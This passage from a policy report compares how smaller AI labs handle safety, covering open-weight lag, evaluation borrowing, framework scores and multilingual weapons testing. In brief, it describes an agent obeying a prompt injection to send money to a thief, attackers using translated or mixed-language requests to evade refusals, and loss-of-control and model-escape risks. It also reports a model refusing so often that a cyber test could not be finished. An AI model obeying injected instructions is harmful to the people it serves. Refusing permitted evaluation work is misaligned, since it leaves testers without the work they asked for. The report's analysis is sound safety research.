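The reviewers concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They pointed out that an attacker needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as information. They also wanted better tests for future models, so a company can't treat the review as clearance for a model it releases in 2026.

### The case for studying present harms

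Cohere has defended its priorities more openly than the other labs. In October 2025, its head of safety, Goldfarb-Tarrant, spoke at Chatham House, a London policy institute, and repeated her argument that risk depends on context. She said she worried about problems already occurring in businesses and did not belong to the camp that fears catastrophic abilities in enormous models. Cohere (2025) likewise introduced its safety framework as part of a focus on "real-world risks" and the needs of business customers.

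Part of the argument is that a smaller lab can do more good where few others work, such as on the language gap that Peppin and colleagues describe. A lab with good Hindi or Korean speakers may therefore learn more by testing refusals in those languages than by repeating an English deception experiment that a richer company has already run.

Failures in everyday business tasks are also common and easy to underestimate. Goldfarb-Tarrant said the best models of 2025 succeeded about 70% of the time on a standard test in which agents handle airline and shopping requests. Cohere has customers in finance and medicine, where even a 5% failure rate may be too high. She also said a shortage of computing power usually held her team back, so a large new programme on deception would probably take resources from work on these failures.

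The rest of the argument is that these labs' models trail those of the leading labs, so the leaders should discover new dangers first, and that smaller labs can reuse what the leaders publish. LG has already adopted an outside benchmark, and all six labs use training or analysis methods that began elsewhere.

Goldfarb-Tarrant conceded that companies put resources where there is market pressure, and that market pressure matches the public good only imperfectly. She wanted regulation to fill the gaps. Harm to people who aren't customers is one such gap.

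### The case against waiting

Critics point out that nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk. In the test, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

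Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replied that open models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos called the benefit overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang, he said, can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's successful defence does little to answer him, since a hospital has fewer specialists and older equipment than a technology company.

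A model's mistakes can do more harm when it runs as an agent, because it can act on them. A bank's agent that falls for a prompt injection could send money to a thief before any employee notices. A page promoting Cohere's safety framework to government agencies describes the framework as "specifically designed for public sector deployment". Cohere can't watch agents that run on a customer's own systems, so it has to rely on tests beforehand or on reports from the customer.

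### How dangerous is a model some months behind?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based the estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber ability separately. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and placed them in simulated company networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and in the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025,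 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists its research on the subject, includes a newer cyber estimate from October.

| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
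| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber, several benchmarks | 6–7 months |

None of these figures measures the six labs' models. Epoch's average tracks whichever open models are strongest, and AISI tested only GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese. The estimates might roughly fit Mistral Large 4 if Arthur Mensch is right that it beats the Chinese models on cyber tasks. The other labs' models could be much further behind, and some are not open.

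The estimates are also uncertain for the models they do cover. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. At the top of that interval, it would match GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But testers often run open models through other companies' servers, which may make those models look worse than they are.

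AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected bank. AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, such as biology, from its cyber results.

How dangerous a trailing lab's model is depends on what the leading models could already do, so even a precise lag wouldn't settle the question. A lab that stays a year behind will, in November 2027, release a model about as capable as the best of November 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber than the strongest closed American models. Yet its successor, GLM-5.3, was good enough to threaten ordinary people while still trailing. In October, Epoch AI reported that it had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000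 each.

The lag is a fairly good reason to worry less about misuse by strangers, but a poor reason to worry less about agents that fail inside a customer's systems. If a stronger model is already free to download, a criminal gains little from a weaker one by Cohere or LG. But a stronger Chinese model doesn't make a bank's own agent safer. Whether that agent obeys a hidden instruction depends on the model the bank installed and the controls around it, and a less capable model may be easier to fool.

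### Can a lab borrow its methods?

Borrowing a safety method works well when the method is public and simple to run. For example, any lab can download XSTest and count how often its model refuses harmless questions.

Weapons tests are harder to borrow, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. Developers increasingly keep such tests private because the questions can contain dangerous details and a model trained on them would get a misleading score. The Forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This requires experts who can design realistic tasks and tell a useful answer from a confident but wrong one.

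Smaller labs may find little finished work to borrow on deception and loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. It found that protections against loss of control were far behind other protections, and that most companies described open research questions instead of measures they would take. A smaller lab that waits for the leading labs to solve these problems may wait a long time. It also can't assume that the results of an experiment on Claude or GPT apply to its own model, which had different training data and safety training.

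A lab could hire an outside tester, as Cohere and AI21 have done for red-teaming. That is probably the most realistic choice for a company of 70 people. But the company still needs someone on staff who can decide what to test, notice when the tester has missed something, and argue for delaying a release.

### Can governance or reliability work replace risk testing?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 developers with published safety frameworks, including Cohere and Naver. Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI scored such frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

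Cohere scored zero on having a policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. Naver scored 90% on both board oversight and how often it commits to evaluating its models, but zero on measures to keep a dangerous model from being stolen or escaping.

These scores cover what the companies had written by late 2025, which may differ from what they did. Naver has since replaced its framework. The criteria concern catastrophic risk, so a framework written mainly to protect business data was bound to score badly. Cohere would consider that focus reasonable, while SaferAI's researchers treat it as a gap.

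Naver's result shows how governance and testing depend on each other. A board that meets often can stop a dangerous release only if somebody has tested for the danger and reported it. Rules for users also depend on testing. Cohere's policy, in a copy published by ConductAtlas, forbids people to provide "serious uplift" to anyone trying to build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Cohere can't know whether its model can provide such uplift without testing it.

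Research on reliability can't replace risk testing, since accuracy doesn't prevent misuse or loss of control. But researchers who work on reliability do learn some of the skills that risk testing needs, such as checking an automatic judge's verdicts against those of human readers.

### Weapons tests in other languages

The smaller labs could contribute most by testing for dangerous abilities in more languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports in its July brief that public tests for weapons and advanced cyber risks are mostly in English, although attackers may use any language. An attacker might translate a forbidden request, mix languages, or write the request in another alphabet.

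Translating the English tests would leave many of these problems unsolved. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automatic judges' ratings differed noticeably from those of human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. The danger of an answer can also depend on the country. For example, advice on obtaining a biological material helps an attacker more where no law controls its sale.

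The uplift a model provides may differ between languages. As an invented example, suppose English speakers can complete 60% of the planning for an attack with a search engine and 65% with a search engine and a model. Speakers of a language with far fewer web pages might complete 30% without the model and 50% with it. The second group completes less overall, but the model adds 20 percentage points for them and only five for the English speakers. A developer that measured uplift only in English would miss this difference, which is why the Forum wants a separate baseline for each language.

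The Forum doesn't name any of the six labs, but several have skills that such a project would need. Cohere Labs has worked with native speakers of dozens of languages, and Naver and LG know Korean law, slang and institutions. Their staff could write natural prompts, spot translations that lose the original meaning, and check whether an automatic judge interprets the answers correctly.

They would also need specialists in weapons or computer security, because the Forum considers native fluency necessary but not sufficient. Cohere Labs usually works with open data and volunteers around the world, which would be unsafe for this material. Translators and online translation services could leak dangerous details, and export controls may limit who can read the prompts.

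The Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes bring the two groups of experts together and supply secure facilities. South Korea's institute did something similar with Scale AI on ROK-FORTRESS. A comparable project in Hindi or Arabic could use Cohere's language expertise without requiring the company to build its own team of weapons experts.
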